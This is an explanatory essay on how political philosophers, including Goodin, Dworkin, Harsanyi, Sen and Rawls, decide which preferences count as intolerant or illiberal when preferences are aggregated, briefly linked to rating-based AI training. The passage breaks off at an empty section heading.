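# Which preferences count as intolerant or illiberal

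## What it means to call a preference intolerant or illiberal

Many public decisions combine people's preferences. Elections do this with votes, and some methods of training AI systems do it with people's ratings of a model's answers. Theories of collective choice address how preferences should be combined, and some hold that certain preferences should not count. On this view, if most of a town wants to stop a religious minority from building a place of worship, the size of the majority is no reason to stop them. One of several versions of this idea is the political theorist Robert Goodin's proposal to "launder" preferences before acting on them. Each version requires someone to identify which preferences are intolerant.

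A *preference* is a person's wish for one outcome or policy over another. *Aggregation* means combining many people's preferences into one collective ranking or decision. A *preference filter* is a rule that people or software use to remove some preferences before aggregation.

A filter that excludes intolerant preferences can decide an outcome without removing many people. Suppose that 60 of a town's 100 residents want the council to refuse the minority's building permit and 40 want it granted. If the filter removes 21 of the 60, the vote becomes 39 against 40 and the permit is granted. The outcome then depends on whoever judges whether those 21 residents oppose the permit because they dislike the minority or because they worry about traffic.

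Designers of AI systems face the same task. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) separates preferences about one's own welfare from all-things-considered judgments, which include moral and legal considerations. It questions whether everyone's all-things-considered judgments deserve equal weight, since most of the people rating a model's answers might be insensitive to some form of discrimination. *Justice After Identity* (2026) concludes that AI developers need a procedure for "distinguishing legitimate pluralism from preventable harm", but people disagree about which preferences belong in each category.

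### Toleration and intolerance

*Toleration* means permitting something one objects to and could hinder. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration* article lists three conditions: a negative judgment, the power to act on it, and deliberate restraint. People who like their neighbours' religion, or have no opinion of it, are not tolerating it. A slave who puts up with a master is not tolerating the master either, because the slave lacks the power to act on any objection.

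Philosophers disagree about how much power a tolerant person needs. Cohen (2013), in *Contemporary Liberalism and Toleration*, requires only that people believe they could interfere. Rainer Forst, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration* entry, counts even a powerless minority as tolerant if it would not suppress others once it had the power. Forst's version fits preferences better, because a single voter or survey respondent can hinder almost nobody, so their preferences are better judged by what they would want done.

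An *intolerant preference* is a wish to deny others a freedom because one objects to them or to what they do. Disapproval alone does not make a preference intolerant. Someone who thinks a religion is false and harmful but wants the law to leave its followers alone is being tolerant.

This definition does not settle which preferences are intolerant by itself, because applying it requires already knowing which freedoms people are entitled to. Nearly everyone objects to murder and wants the law to forbid it, and nobody calls that intolerance. T. M. Scanlon (1996) uses this example in *The Difficulty of Tolerance* to distinguish things that no one ought to tolerate. Forst calls toleration a "normatively dependent" concept because the grounds for objecting, for permitting and for drawing a limit must come from elsewhere, such as a theory of justice.

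### Illiberal, non-liberal and undemocratic

"Intolerant" and "illiberal" mean different things, though "illiberal" is often used in place of "intolerant". Wanting the council to refuse a mosque because one dislikes Muslims is intolerant. An *illiberal preference* is a wish that, if fulfilled, would violate a basic liberty owed to everyone. For example, someone who wants the police to hold burglary suspects for a year without trial has an illiberal preference, but may not object to anyone's religion or way of life.

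*Non-liberal* means not organised around individual liberty, though not necessarily violating it. For example, a monastery whose monks own nothing, obey an abbot and can leave whenever they like is non-liberal but treats no one unjustly. *Undemocratic* means contrary to fair elections or equal political power, as in the wish that graduates' votes count twice. A country could adopt that rule without restricting freedom of speech or religion.

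Political scientists who study illiberalism also distinguish being illiberal from being undemocratic. Enyedi (2024), in *Concept and Varieties of Illiberalism*, defines illiberalism as the rejection of limited power, a neutral state or an open society, and describes classical Athens as an illiberal democracy because it lacked constitutional rights, protection for minorities and proper checks on power.

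Scholars define illiberalism differently, and the differences have political consequences. Marlène Laruelle ties it to traditional hierarchy and cultural homogeneity, which excludes almost all of today's left. Enyedi calls a concept "simply, one-sided" if it leaves out Venezuela under Chávez and Maduro, or progressive activists who try to deny their opponents a platform. Jasper Kauth and Desmond King count unequal treatment of outsiders as illiberal. Enyedi does not treat the exclusion of non-citizens as central to the concept, and lists the openness of borders among the subjects on which liberal democrats may legitimately disagree. A voter who wants a nearly closed border may therefore be illiberal by one definition and an ordinary participant in democratic politics by another. People use the word even more loosely in public debate, where, according to Kauth in *Anti-democratic or exclusionary?*,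 it shifts between an analytical label and an accusation against an opponent.

### Popper's paradox and Locke's exclusions

The best-known argument for refusing toleration to some people is the philosopher Karl Popper's paradox of tolerance. If a society tolerates even those who want to destroy toleration, they may succeed, and toleration will disappear along with the tolerant. Popper (1945), in a note to *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, attached a condition that people who cite the paradox tend to leave out. As long as rational argument and public opinion can keep intolerant philosophies in check, he wrote, suppressing them "would certainly be most unwise". He reserved the right to use force for cases where opponents denounce all argument, forbid their followers to listen to it and teach them to answer with fists or pistols. He was not entirely consistent, since he went on to place "any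 movement preaching intolerance" outside the law. Mounk, in *Yes, You Do Have to Tolerate the Intolerant*, thinks Popper had only violence and incitement in mind, and admits the passage could be clearer.

On either reading, Popper's note gives no method for identifying the intolerant, so writers have applied the paradox to different groups. Mounk cites German writers who used it to argue for outlawing the populist party Alternative for Germany, and a writer in the *Daily Telegraph* who used it against fundamentalist Islam.

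Popper's condition is also about when to silence people, much as John Rawls would restrict an intolerant sect only when it endangered the liberty of others. Which preferences to filter out is a different question, because filtering leaves a preference out of the count without silencing anyone. Someone who politely advocates banning a religion and is always willing to hear the other side meets Popper's standard of conduct, but their preference is still intolerant.

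Forst warns that "no toleration of the intolerant" is a dangerous slogan, because calling a group intolerant is so often one-sided. The history of the idea supports this warning. In *Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689), John Locke argued that governments have no business enforcing religion, but he made exceptions. He denied toleration to people who would not teach the duty of tolerating others, to any church whose members, simply by joining, entered "the protection and service of another prince", and to atheists, because promises and oaths "can have no hold" on them. His example for the churches was a Muslim who lived under a Christian ruler but was bound to obey the Mufti of Constantinople, who in turn obeyed the Ottoman emperor.

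Locke's case for denying toleration to atheists and to Catholics, whom readers have long taken to be his main target, depended on disputed claims. He conceded that no sect openly teaches that its members may break their promises or depose a ruler of another faith, but he found those doctrines "in other words", for instance in the teaching that faith need not be kept with heretics. This was an opponent's reading of what Catholics believed. Goldie (2010) explains in *Locke on Religious Toleration* that Locke objected to political doctrines and not to Catholic theology, and that eighteenth-century Catholics therefore set out to show that their church held no such doctrines. Locke himself had once considered both sides of the question. Walmsley and Waldmann, in *John Locke and the Toleration of Catholics*, describe a 1667 manuscript that, according to Christ's College, Cambridge, consists essentially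 of two lists of reasons, for and against tolerating Catholics.

Locke's case against atheists rested on the psychological claim that fear of divine punishment is what guarantees moral conduct. Walmsley and Waldmann's *Locke, Toleration and Political Participation* presents another manuscript, containing Locke's notes on a 1669 book by the clergyman Samuel Parker, in which Locke works towards this view. His contemporary Pierre Bayle thought that any sincere person, including an atheist, could grasp the basic moral truths by reason. If Bayle was right, Locke's main reason for excluding atheists fails.

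### Four contested wishes

Locke and the Catholics disagreed mostly about what Catholics believed. In many present-day disputes, each side knows what the other wants and accuses it of denying somebody a right. Four preferences from such disputes are useful tests for any definition.

| Case | The wish | The right it restricts | The right its supporters say it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious communal norms | "Members of our faith should be bound by its marriage rules." | A member's freedom to marry and divorce by choice | Freedom of religion, including a community's freedom to live by its own law |
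| Hate-speech restrictions | "The law should punish speech that stirs up hatred against racial or religious groups." | Freedom of expression | The security and equal standing of the people under attack |
| Immigration limits | "The government should admit far fewer immigrants." | Would-be immigrants' freedom to move, and residents' freedom to bring in relatives or hire from abroad | The citizens' right to decide together who joins them |
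| Majoritarian reforms | "Parliament should be able to override the constitutional court." | The individual's right to a court's protection against the majority | The voters' right to govern themselves through the people they elect |

A majoritarian reform is a change that lets an elected majority act with fewer checks from courts or other bodies.

In each row, both supporters and opponents can sincerely describe themselves as defending a right. Often no policy avoids the clash. Cohen gives the example of abortion, where permitting it overrides the Roman Catholic's view and forbidding it overrides the view of a utilitarian who thinks that permission does more good. Scanlon sees the same pattern in disputes over hate speech, where both sides are motivated by the idea of tolerance. One side wants to protect a threatened group, and the other wants to protect a workable system of free expression.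 He adds that the boundaries of tolerance are indeterminate, which makes the charge of intolerance "a powerful political coin".

People who accept the same definition of an illiberal preference can still classify the same preferences differently, because they disagree about which liberties are protected, whose liberty counts, and which reasons are enough to restrict it.

Whether a preference for strict immigration limits is illiberal depends largely on whose liberty counts. A strict limit may violate many liberties of the people it keeps out if states owe basic liberties to everyone, but it violates none if states owe them only to their own members. Scanlon bases tolerance on the relation between fellow citizens, so his account has little bearing on immigration. He grants in a footnote that refusing people membership on racial or cultural grounds can be intolerant, but he does not discuss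 which limits on immigration are just.

The marriage rule raises the same question inside a community, because an adult convert has agreed to the rule but a daughter born into the faith has not. Cohen imagines intelligent adults who freely join a new religion, give up their own autonomy and agree to raise their children by something close to brainwashing. He reads Rawls's early theory as ruling out toleration of this, even though the parents chose carefully. The answer also depends on what "bound" means. Scanlon sees nothing intolerant in a church that withholds its sacraments from people who clearly lack its beliefs, which is different from a state refusing to recognise their marriages.

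On hate speech, people disagree about whether freedom of expression includes a freedom to vilify, and whether it may be limited to protect someone's standing or only to prevent violence. The wish to give parliament the last word over the constitutional court raises the question of whether a court's protection against the majority is itself a basic liberty or one of several ways to protect the others. On the second view, giving parliament the last word need not violate any liberty.

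### Person, doctrine, policy or motive

Suppose that everyone agreed on the answers. Whoever writes the filter would still have to choose what to apply it to.

A filter on *persons* removes all of an intolerant person's preferences, so a racist loses a say on bus routes as well as on race. Locke treated atheists this way, whatever they wanted. Scanlon defends the opposite position on the right to speak. He argues that an intolerant view has no claim to representation, but the people who hold it are entitled to a hearing as fellow citizens.

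A filter on *doctrines* excludes preferences because of the doctrine behind them, as Locke did with Catholics. This approach is mistaken whenever a believer does not want what critics say the doctrine demands. Many Catholics, for example, did not want to depose any ruler.

A filter applied to *policies* requires knowing only what people want, and it treats everyone who wants the same thing alike. This makes it appealing, but it also means the filter can't distinguish between motives. If two voters both want far fewer immigrants, one because they dislike the newcomers' race and the other because they worry about rising rents, the filter must keep both preferences or drop both.

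An intolerant preference is a wish to deny a freedom because one objects to someone, so filtering out intolerant preferences seems to mean filtering by motive. That would exclude only the voter who dislikes the newcomers' race. Whether a preference is illiberal depends on what the policy would do to people's liberties. If strict limits on immigration violate no basic liberty, the preference of the voter with the racial motive is intolerant but not illiberal. If they do violate one, that preference and the preference of the voter worried about rents are both illiberal, but only the first is intolerant.

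Motives are hard to identify, even one's own. Scanlon would like to remove "In God We Trust" from American coins and can cite the constitutional rule against establishing a religion, but he admits that his motives are "strongly partisan". An official or a program judging a one-line survey answer has far less evidence than Scanlon, who had a whole essay to examine himself. And once people learn that motives count, anyone who wants fewer immigrants has a reason to cite the effect on rents, whatever their actual motive.

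## Tests based on whether a preference concerns other people's lives

One way to avoid guessing at motives is to look at whose life a preference is about. Wanting to pray is a preference about one's own life, and wanting the neighbours to stop praying is a preference about theirs. People can tell the two apart without an opinion on religion, so such a test looks politically neutral.

Philosophers developed such tests largely to repair utilitarianism. The relevant form of utilitarianism holds that the best policy maximizes the total satisfaction of people's preferences, weighted by their strength. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a prejudiced majority that finds the mere presence of a small minority unpleasant. If the majority is large enough, its relief at the minority's removal outweighs everything the minority loses. R. M. Hare, a utilitarian, replied that no actual Nazis had desires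 strong enough to outweigh such losses. In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000), the law professor Howard Chang answers that the desires need not be strong if enough people have them.

Suppose that removal would reduce the satisfaction of each of ten people by 1,000 units and increase that of each member of the majority by one unit. A majority of 10,001 would then be enough to justify it. Giving the prejudiced preferences half weight would only raise the figure to 20,001. Anyone who wants to rule the policy out however large the majority has to give these preferences no weight. Chang adds that the problem also arises in ordinary politics, where the satisfaction of xenophobic voters could tip a close decision about immigration.

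### Leaving out preferences about other people

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called a preference *personal* if it is for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, and *external* if it is about what other people should have or do. In his example, a white applicant wants a law school to keep excluding black students. The preference is personal if he wants to improve his own chances of admission, external if he holds black people in contempt, and both if he has both motives.

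Dworkin's argument for excluding external preferences starts from the appeal of utilitarianism, which is that it weighs everyone's preferences on the same scale. Suppose many people adore a woman called Sarah and want her preferences to count double. A law that gave her double weight would be unfair. But if officials count her admirers' wish like any other preference, a rule that looks neutral still gives Sarah more than she would otherwise get.

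Dislike has the opposite effect. Suppose a council has one spare hall, which ten Muslims want for prayers and eight badminton players want for games, all equally strongly. The Muslims get the hall if only those preferences count. Then three neighbours who would never use it say they would rather it went to anyone but Muslims. The count becomes eleven to ten for badminton, and the Muslims lose because of what other people think of them. In a passage that Chang quotes, Dworkin objects that a person's chances would depend on the "respect or affection" that others have for him or his way of life. He concluded that counting external preferences defeats the equal concern that justified counting preferences.

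Dworkin knew that a ballot doesn't show which part of a vote reflects personal preferences. He therefore defended legal rights, such as freedom of expression, as a way to block decisions that probably depended on external preferences.

H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, objected that leaving out the three neighbours' wish fails to treat the neighbours as equals. Dworkin had called counting such wishes "a form of double counting", and Hart thought ignoring them was undercounting. Dworkin replied that preferences are not like votes. Someone who votes for another person's benefit has used up their vote, but the neighbours' wishes about their own lives still count in full, and their view of Muslims is counted as well. Chang thinks "double counting" begs the question, because the wish looks like an extra only to someone who has already decided that it shouldn't count. Dworkin later said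 he had meant the phrase as a summary of his argument, not as an argument in itself.

Chang accepts the distinction but draws it differently. Dworkin would also leave out personal preferences that depend on external ones, such as an ascetic's wish to consume less so that others can have more. Chang points out that, on this view, the satisfaction environmentalists get from recycling wouldn't count, and the government would have a reason to make them recycle less. He would count people's moral convictions where they shape how those people want to live, but not where they are about how others should live. For example, a Muslim's wish to eat halal food would count, but a wish that nobody else sell pork would not.

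### Whether the test can stay neutral about politics

Dworkin gave a fuller reason for the exclusion by imagining a Nazi who wants Aryans to have more of their preferences fulfilled, and Jews fewer, because of who they are. Utilitarians believe that everyone's preferences have an equal claim to be fulfilled, so they must believe that the Nazi's theory of justice is false and that officials should work to defeat it. Dworkin thought it contradictory to tell the same officials to satisfy the Nazi's preference as energetically as any other.

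This argument depends on judging the Nazi's theory false. A person who did not already accept that everyone counts equally would find no contradiction in satisfying the Nazi's preferences. Chang notes that the same reasoning would require a utilitarian to ignore preferences that flow from any rival political theory, including Rawls's, which is also egalitarian. A follower of Rawls could presumably use the argument to exclude utilitarians' preferences.

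Some critics doubt that there is any contradiction. Chang observes that utilitarians can think a theory false, argue against it, and still count the satisfaction of those who believe it. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell do this when they reject notions of fairness but count people's "tastes for fairness" like any other taste. *External Preferences and Liberal Equality* (1994) makes the related point that if the Nazi's preference won the count, its justification would be utilitarian, which would undercut the Nazi's own claim that Nazi theory is true. Dworkin had allowed for something similar where the count is only a procedure for choosing a constitution among rival theories, but he denied that it could work for a utilitarianism that claims to be a complete theory of justice.

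If the critics are right, consistency alone doesn't force anyone to drop the Nazi's preference, so the reason for dropping it must be moral. Chang's reason is that a utilitarian who counts political opinions becomes partly "a political pollster", ready to make some people's lives worse to satisfy popular theories the utilitarian thinks are false. Chang prefers to start from the principle that everyone is owed equal concern and respect, and he calls the result a liberal theory. This is more candid than claiming neutrality, but it gives people who reject the principle no reason to accept the filter.

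### Leaving out malice

The economist John Harsanyi at first proposed to exclude much less. In an essay that Sen and Williams (1982) reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, he counts people's special concern for their families and friends and excludes only "clearly antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment, and malice". He argues that our moral commitments to other people rest on general goodwill, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person can oblige us to help that person hurt someone else out of spite. He holds that spiteful people still belong to the moral community, but that the hostile part of their personality has "no claim for a hearing".

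Harsanyi also corrects preferences for mistakes, replacing what people actually want with what they would want if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were calm. A resident who opposes a mosque only because of a false rumour that it will close the local school would then stop opposing it. The antisocial preferences on Harsanyi's list are those that survive this correction.

Harsanyi admitted that he had no general test for which preferences belong on the list, and he left the problem for another occasion. The philosopher Leonard Nelson had distinguished legitimate from illegitimate interests, but without giving a clear criterion. The lack of a test matters in cases of resentment. A tenant who resents a landlord for cheating him feels ill will, but many people would call it justified. Deciding whether they are right requires a view of what the landlord owed the tenant.

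A group can also lose out when nobody wishes it harm. Chang describes a white man who is pleased when black people succeed but more pleased when white people do. If many white people feel the same way and officials count their preferences, black people will get less. According to Chang, Harsanyi later came to agree with Dworkin and endorsed excluding all external preferences, even altruistic ones.

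### Removing preferences or removing options

Goodin proposes laundering preferences as an alternative to protecting people through rights. In *Laundering preferences* (1995), a chapter of *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*, he argues that philosophers turned to rights too soon, before asking why people want what they want and what else they want.

He distinguishes two kinds of filter. An *output filter* rules out certain options however many people want them, as a constitutional right to worship rules out a ban on mosques. An *input filter* removes certain preferences before anyone adds them up. Under a right to worship, residents who dislike Muslims can't get their ban, but their dislike can still affect how many parking spaces the mosque must provide. An input filter would remove the dislike from that decision too. An output filter also denies the ban to residents who wanted it for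 harmless reasons.

Goodin gives two reasons for preferring input filters to rights. First, defenders of rights usually want to protect a private sphere, but almost everything people do affects somebody. John Stuart Mill therefore defined private actions as those that don't harm certain interests which "ought to be considered as rights", which makes it circular to justify rights by saying that they protect private actions. Second, input filters protect people's dignity. If officials weigh a wish to humiliate a minority alongside everyone else's wishes, they have already shown the minority disrespect, even if a right then prevents them from acting on it.

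Goodin offers five grounds for laundering preferences, four of which appeal to other things the same person wants. People may have chosen in ignorance. They may have agreed to give up their meddlesome preferences on condition that others do the same. They may wish they didn't have a particular prejudice. Or a preference may conflict with something to which they are implicitly committed. Goodin's boldest example is the sadist, who enjoys kicking a man more than kicking a dog only because society recognises that a man has greater dignity. The sadist therefore has a stake in public policy that respects human dignity.

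These four grounds seem neutral because they appeal only to a person's own wishes to justify overruling him. But none of them applies to the most determined bigot, who simply wants a minority gone and so gets nothing out of its members' dignity, knows the facts, approves of his own prejudice and would refuse any truce. Goodin's remaining ground does apply to him, but it is a moral claim, taken from Harsanyi. It holds that sympathy is the reason for satisfying preferences, and that sympathy can't require anyone to satisfy cruel ones.

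Goodin also thinks that people launder many of their preferences themselves. One vote almost never decides an election, so voters gain little by voting selfishly and are free to vote for what they think is right. He cites research in which voters responded to the state of the national economy rather than to their own finances. This kind of laundering has the opposite effect to Dworkin's test, because voters suppress their selfish preferences and express their views about what is good for everyone, many of which are external preferences.

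Goodin suggests changing the rules of parliamentary debate to deal with the prejudices that remain. The American Congress already forbids its members to abuse one another, and he would extend that protection to citizens, so that nobody could defend a bill in the chamber with racist arguments. Representatives could still pass the bill and boast about its purpose outside the chamber. Goodin accepts that this would be little more than a "polite fiction", but thinks it worth having because people convey indignities mostly through symbols. The rule would filter out very little prejudice, since representatives could still vote as their prejudiced constituents wished.

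### Two readers and one book

Critics often call majority decisions illiberal because a majority could decide what colour your walls should be. Sen (1970) showed in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* that individual liberty can conflict even with unanimous preferences. He used the weak form of the *Pareto principle*, which economists rarely question. It holds that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, the preferred outcome is better for society.

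Sen's example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would prefer to watch Prude read it in discomfort.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude's ranking | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd's ranking | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

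Now compare the outcomes in pairs, leaving each reader to decide about his own reading:

- Between Lewd reading the book and nobody reading it, the decision is Lewd's, so Lewd reading it is better.
- Between nobody reading the book and Prude reading it, the decision is Prude's, so nobody reading it is better.
- Between Prude reading the book and Lewd reading it, both prefer that Prude read it, so by the Pareto principle that is better.

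Prude reading the book is therefore better than Lewd reading it, which is better than nobody reading it, which is better than Prude reading it. The ranking is circular, so whichever outcome society chooses, another is better.

One reply is that meddlesome preferences should not count. Prude's wish to keep the book from Lewd and Lewd's wish to inflict it on Prude are both external. Without them, Lewd wants to read the book and Prude doesn't. The unanimous preference for Prude to read it disappears, and Lewd reading it ranks highest. The economist James Mirrlees takes roughly this view. Sen and Williams report that he proposed ignoring some effects on people who could "just decide not to be unhappy" about what others read. Sen himself concluded that the Pareto principle must sometimes be set aside.

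Both answers reject an outcome that Prude and Lewd prefer. The philosopher Allan Gibbard would let them trade, with Prude agreeing to read the book and Lewd agreeing not to. Sen objected that a convinced liberal might refuse such a deal. Chang replies that then they don't both prefer the trade, all things considered, so liberty doesn't conflict with a unanimous preference.

Chang builds his own rule on Gibbard's idea. External preferences count when everybody prefers the same outcome, because overriding willing adults would be paternalistic. They don't count when people's preferences conflict, because then somebody would have to make a sacrifice to satisfy another person's views about how to live. Kaplow and Shavell find it odd that external preferences would count in favour of a policy that left everyone better off, one person by only a penny, but not if that person lost a penny instead.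 Chang answers that the different treatment is justified because someone is now worse off, however slightly.

Two readers can agree, but a country's citizens are never unanimous about immigration or the powers of the courts. In politics, Chang's rule therefore has almost the same effect as excluding all external preferences.

### The four cases

Leaving out external preferences, which are wishes about what other people should have or do, excludes all four contested wishes: to bind fellow believers to marriage rules, punish hateful speech, admit fewer immigrants and let parliament override a court. But it usually excludes the opposing wishes too. The personal preferences that remain on both sides often have little to do with the dispute.

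| Case | A personal preference that would still count | An opposing preference that would not |
|---|---|---|
| Religious communal norms | A member's wish to marry under the faith's rules | An outsider's wish that members be free to divorce |
| Hate-speech restrictions | A black resident's wish to walk home without abuse | A wish that other people be free to say what they think |
| Immigration limits | A tenant's wish for lower rent | A citizen's wish that refugees find safety |
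| Majoritarian reforms | A taxpayer's wish for a tax cut that the court struck down | A wish that courts protect other people's rights |

Removing external preferences can hurt the people the filter was meant to protect. Suppose that in the town where 60 residents oppose a minority's building permit and 40 support it, 39 of the opponents worry about traffic on their own street and only 15 of the supporters would worship in the building. The filter leaves 39 against 15, so the permit fails by 24 votes instead of 20, because the filter removes 25 of the minority's allies but only 21 of its opponents.

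Excluding external preferences, which concern other people's lives, rules out generous preferences as well as prejudiced ones. Replying to an early article by Dworkin, the lawyer Michael Winger objected that arguments for welfare programmes and charity "must depend on external preferences". Hart raised a similar difficulty about England's legalisation of homosexual relationships in 1967. He suggested that the disinterested preferences of liberals had been decisive, and asked how counting them could have denied anyone equal treatment.

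Dworkin replied that citizens may vote for whatever they think just, including foreign aid and welfare. He rejected treating the popularity of a view about others as a reason for acting on it. The liberals of the 1960s argued that the old law was unjust, and their argument would have been just as good if hardly any heterosexuals had agreed with them.

This answers Hart and Winger, but it makes the test much less useful as a filter, because the test no longer identifies which ballots or survey answers to discard. It restricts only what officials may say in defence of a policy. They still have to show that the policy is just, which is what the two sides in a dispute over hate speech already disagree about.

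Even the line between personal and external preferences is unclear. Chang notes that Dworkin never defined the "goods" that personal preferences are for. If they include the satisfaction of seeing others live as one thinks they should, every external preference is also a personal one. Chang suggests that Dworkin may have meant only a person's own sensory or physical experiences. On that reading, a resident who wants to hear church bells instead of the call to prayer has a personal preference, even if it comes from hostility to Muslims. Dworkin had the same difficulty with people who object to public displays of pornography, and he thought our vocabulary for motives was too crude to separate their tastes from their moral disapproval. He would allow restrictions based on such mixed preferences if they did not seriously harm the people restricted, and he expected reasonable officials to disagree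 about which harms were serious.

Excluding only malicious preferences has the opposite fault, since it excludes almost nothing unless someone can discover people's motives. None of the four wishes expresses ill will as stated, but ill will may motivate any of them, and it need not be aimed at a minority. A supporter of hate-speech laws may mainly want to see bigots suffer, and a supporter of open borders may enjoy the thought of annoying nationalists.

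Even if everyone's motives were known, Harsanyi's list would not exclude preferences for some of the gravest restrictions of liberty. An official who wants to ban a religion to save its followers from hell wishes them well, so nothing on the list applies. Correcting the preference as a factual mistake would require deciding that the official is wrong about hell.

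## Tests based on rejecting equal liberty

An official who wants to ban a religion to save its followers from hell bears them no malice, but he would leave them less free than he is. Some tests therefore depend only on what people want done, not on how they feel. A preference passes if it is compatible with everyone having the same basic liberties, such as freedom of religion, freedom of speech and the vote. Unlike Dworkin's test, a test of equal liberty allows a wish that one's neighbours be free to worship.

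The American philosopher John Rawls developed the best-known tests of this kind. He defended equal liberty with a thought experiment, the *original position*, in which people choose principles for their society without knowing their own religion, wealth or talents. None of them would agree to let one religion rule the others, since it might not be theirs.

### Whether an intolerant sect can complain

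In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) treats people as intolerant if they reject equal liberty. His main example is a religious sect that would suppress other religions if it could, and he extends the argument to political parties whose doctrines commit them to suppressing constitutional liberties once in power. He asks whether such a group can complain if others restrict it, when others may restrict it, and for what purpose.

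He answers that the group can't complain. By a complaint, he means a protest that somebody has broken a principle both sides accept. A sect that wants to ban other religions doesn't accept equal liberty, so it can't appeal to equal liberty when others want to ban the sect.

A sincere member can reply that he applies his principle, that everyone should obey God and accept the truth, as strictly to himself as to anyone else. Rawls doesn't deny that everyone should obey God, but he points out that this leaves open who decides what God requires. He thinks that people in the original position would each insist on deciding for themselves. Even someone who accepts a church as infallible remains free to leave it. The official who wants to save people from hell therefore fails the test even if he is right about hell. This test has an advantage over Harsanyi's approach because nobody has to settle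 the theology first. But the argument works only for people who accept the original position as the right standpoint, and the official may well not accept it.

It doesn't follow that others may suppress the sect. People outside it can object whenever anybody loses a liberty without sufficient reason, and citizens have a duty to uphold a just constitution even when dealing with people who would not uphold it themselves. They may stop the sect's members from violating other people's rights. But Rawls allows them to restrict the sect's freedom only when they "sincerely and with reason believe" that their security and that of free institutions are in danger. Even then, the purpose must be to preserve equal liberty, not to give some people more liberty by sacrificing that of others.

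Rawls expected patience to work in most cases, because people who benefit from free institutions tend to grow attached to them. He made an exception for a sect that starts out too strong or grows too fast to develop this attachment, which he called "a practical dilemma which philosophy alone cannot resolve". Medina, in *Militant Intolerant People*, doubts that patience usually works. He thinks life on the fringe may make intolerant groups more radical, and he cites the Weimar Republic, where extremists of the left and right used their freedom to compete for power. But he also notes that American democracy survived a civil war and two world wars without permanently giving up free speech. These examples suggest that Rawls's optimism suits some countries better than others. Later writers have tried to specify how imminent the danger must be before a state may act.

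Rawls also distinguishes between reasons for refusing toleration. Locke's case against atheists depended on how they behave, so experience could show he was wrong, and Rawls presumes that more experience would have changed Locke's mind. Thomas Aquinas and the Protestant Reformers refused toleration on grounds that were themselves matters of faith, and against such grounds, Rawls writes, "no argument is possible". He considers this difference more fundamental than how many people each would have excluded. Two voters can want the same ban but differ in whether any evidence would lead them to drop it.

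### Reasonable people and reasonable doctrines

Rawls came to think that the citizens of a free society would never all agree on one philosophy, not even the one in his first book. In *Political Liberalism*, first published in 1993, Rawls (2005) therefore looks for principles that people with very different beliefs could share. He expects agreement only from people who are *reasonable*, which he uses as a technical term.

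In Rawls's 1997 essay *Public Reason Revisited*, reasonable people offer others fair terms of cooperation as equals, and keep to those terms even against their own interests if others do the same. They also accept what he calls the *burdens of judgment*, the many reasons why sincere and intelligent people reach different conclusions. For example, evidence on large questions is complicated, and people weigh values differently. Someone who accepts this won't use the state to suppress a view merely because they think it's mistaken.

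Rawls also applies the word "reasonable" to *comprehensive doctrines*, the religious or secular views that guide people's lives as a whole. A doctrine is reasonable if it supports a constitutional democracy with equal basic rights, even if it ranks salvation above every political value. A believer can do both by holding that God wants everyone to have religious freedom, or as Rawls puts it, that "such are the limits God sets to our liberty". His examples of unreasonable doctrines include many fundamentalist religions, the divine right of kings, and dictatorship.

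Sala (2013) explains in *The place of unreasonable people beyond Rawls* that Rawls calls people unreasonable because they are ready to impose their beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are true.

Rawls tests proposals by the *criterion of reciprocity*, under which people who propose a law on a fundamental matter must think that others could reasonably accept their reasons as free and equal citizens. Michael Servetus, a theologian whom the authorities in Calvin's Geneva burned for heresy, could understand why Calvin wanted him dead, but nobody could expect him to accept Calvin's reasons as a free and equal citizen. Rawls thinks that slavery, the denial of religious liberty, a property qualification for voting and the exclusion of women from the vote all fail for the same reason.

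These are easy cases. The test allows most ordinary political disagreement. Rawls accepts a family of liberal views, along with Catholic ideas of the common good if people express them in political terms. Citizens who disagree about whether church schools should receive public money can all be reasonable.

The test can also exclude people on opposite sides of a dispute. McKinnon (2013), in *Vertical Toleration as a Liberal Ideal*, imagines a country called Liberalia where bowler hats have a religious meaning for some men. One minority, the "milliners", wants the law to make all men wear the hats in public, and another, the "secularists", wants the law to forbid them. McKinnon treats both groups as opponents of Rawls's principles, and the law should neither require nor forbid the hats. However, her secularists believe that everyone's freedom of religion is secure only once religious symbols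 disappear from public life. They would say they support equal religious freedom, so counting them as its opponents requires deciding that this freedom includes wearing the hat.

### What the unreasonable lose

In his 1997 essay, Rawls applies the same rules of toleration to reasonable and unreasonable doctrines. Toleration depends on how people behave, and his earlier conditions for restricting an intolerant sect still hold. His remark that a society must contain unreasonable doctrines "like war and disease" therefore does not by itself justify suppressing them.

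Rawls thinks that political power is legitimate only if reasonable citizens could accept the principles behind it. A man who rejects religious freedom because he wants a theocracy is unreasonable in Rawls's sense, so his objection doesn't make it less legitimate for the state to protect that freedom. He can still vote, and the law still protects him.

The philosopher Jonathan Quong develops this position in *Liberalism without Perfection*. He agrees that unreasonable citizens have no claim to a justification they can accept, but holds that they keep the benefits of citizenship. He also thinks people can have a right to do wrong, but not a right to be unreasonable. For example, someone who spends his whole salary on himself may be acting wrongly while exercising a right to his own property. In the 3:16am interview *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection*, Quong denies that neo-Nazis have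 a protected right to march in order to claim that other citizens lack equal standing. He compares such a march to stealing people's property on the grounds that their interests don't matter.

Steiner, in *Unreasonableness and Rights*, objects that Quong gives the wrong reason for prohibiting such conduct. A thief may be unreasonable, but the law should stop him because the property belongs to someone else. Steiner thinks this holds in general, so we need to know what rights people have before deciding what to prohibit.

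On Quong's view, the marchers lose protection because of their aim, so somebody has to judge what that aim is. On Steiner's view, somebody has to show that the march violates a right, such as a right not to be degraded in public, and people who disagree about hate speech disagree about whether that right exists.

### Unreasonable beliefs and unreasonable politics

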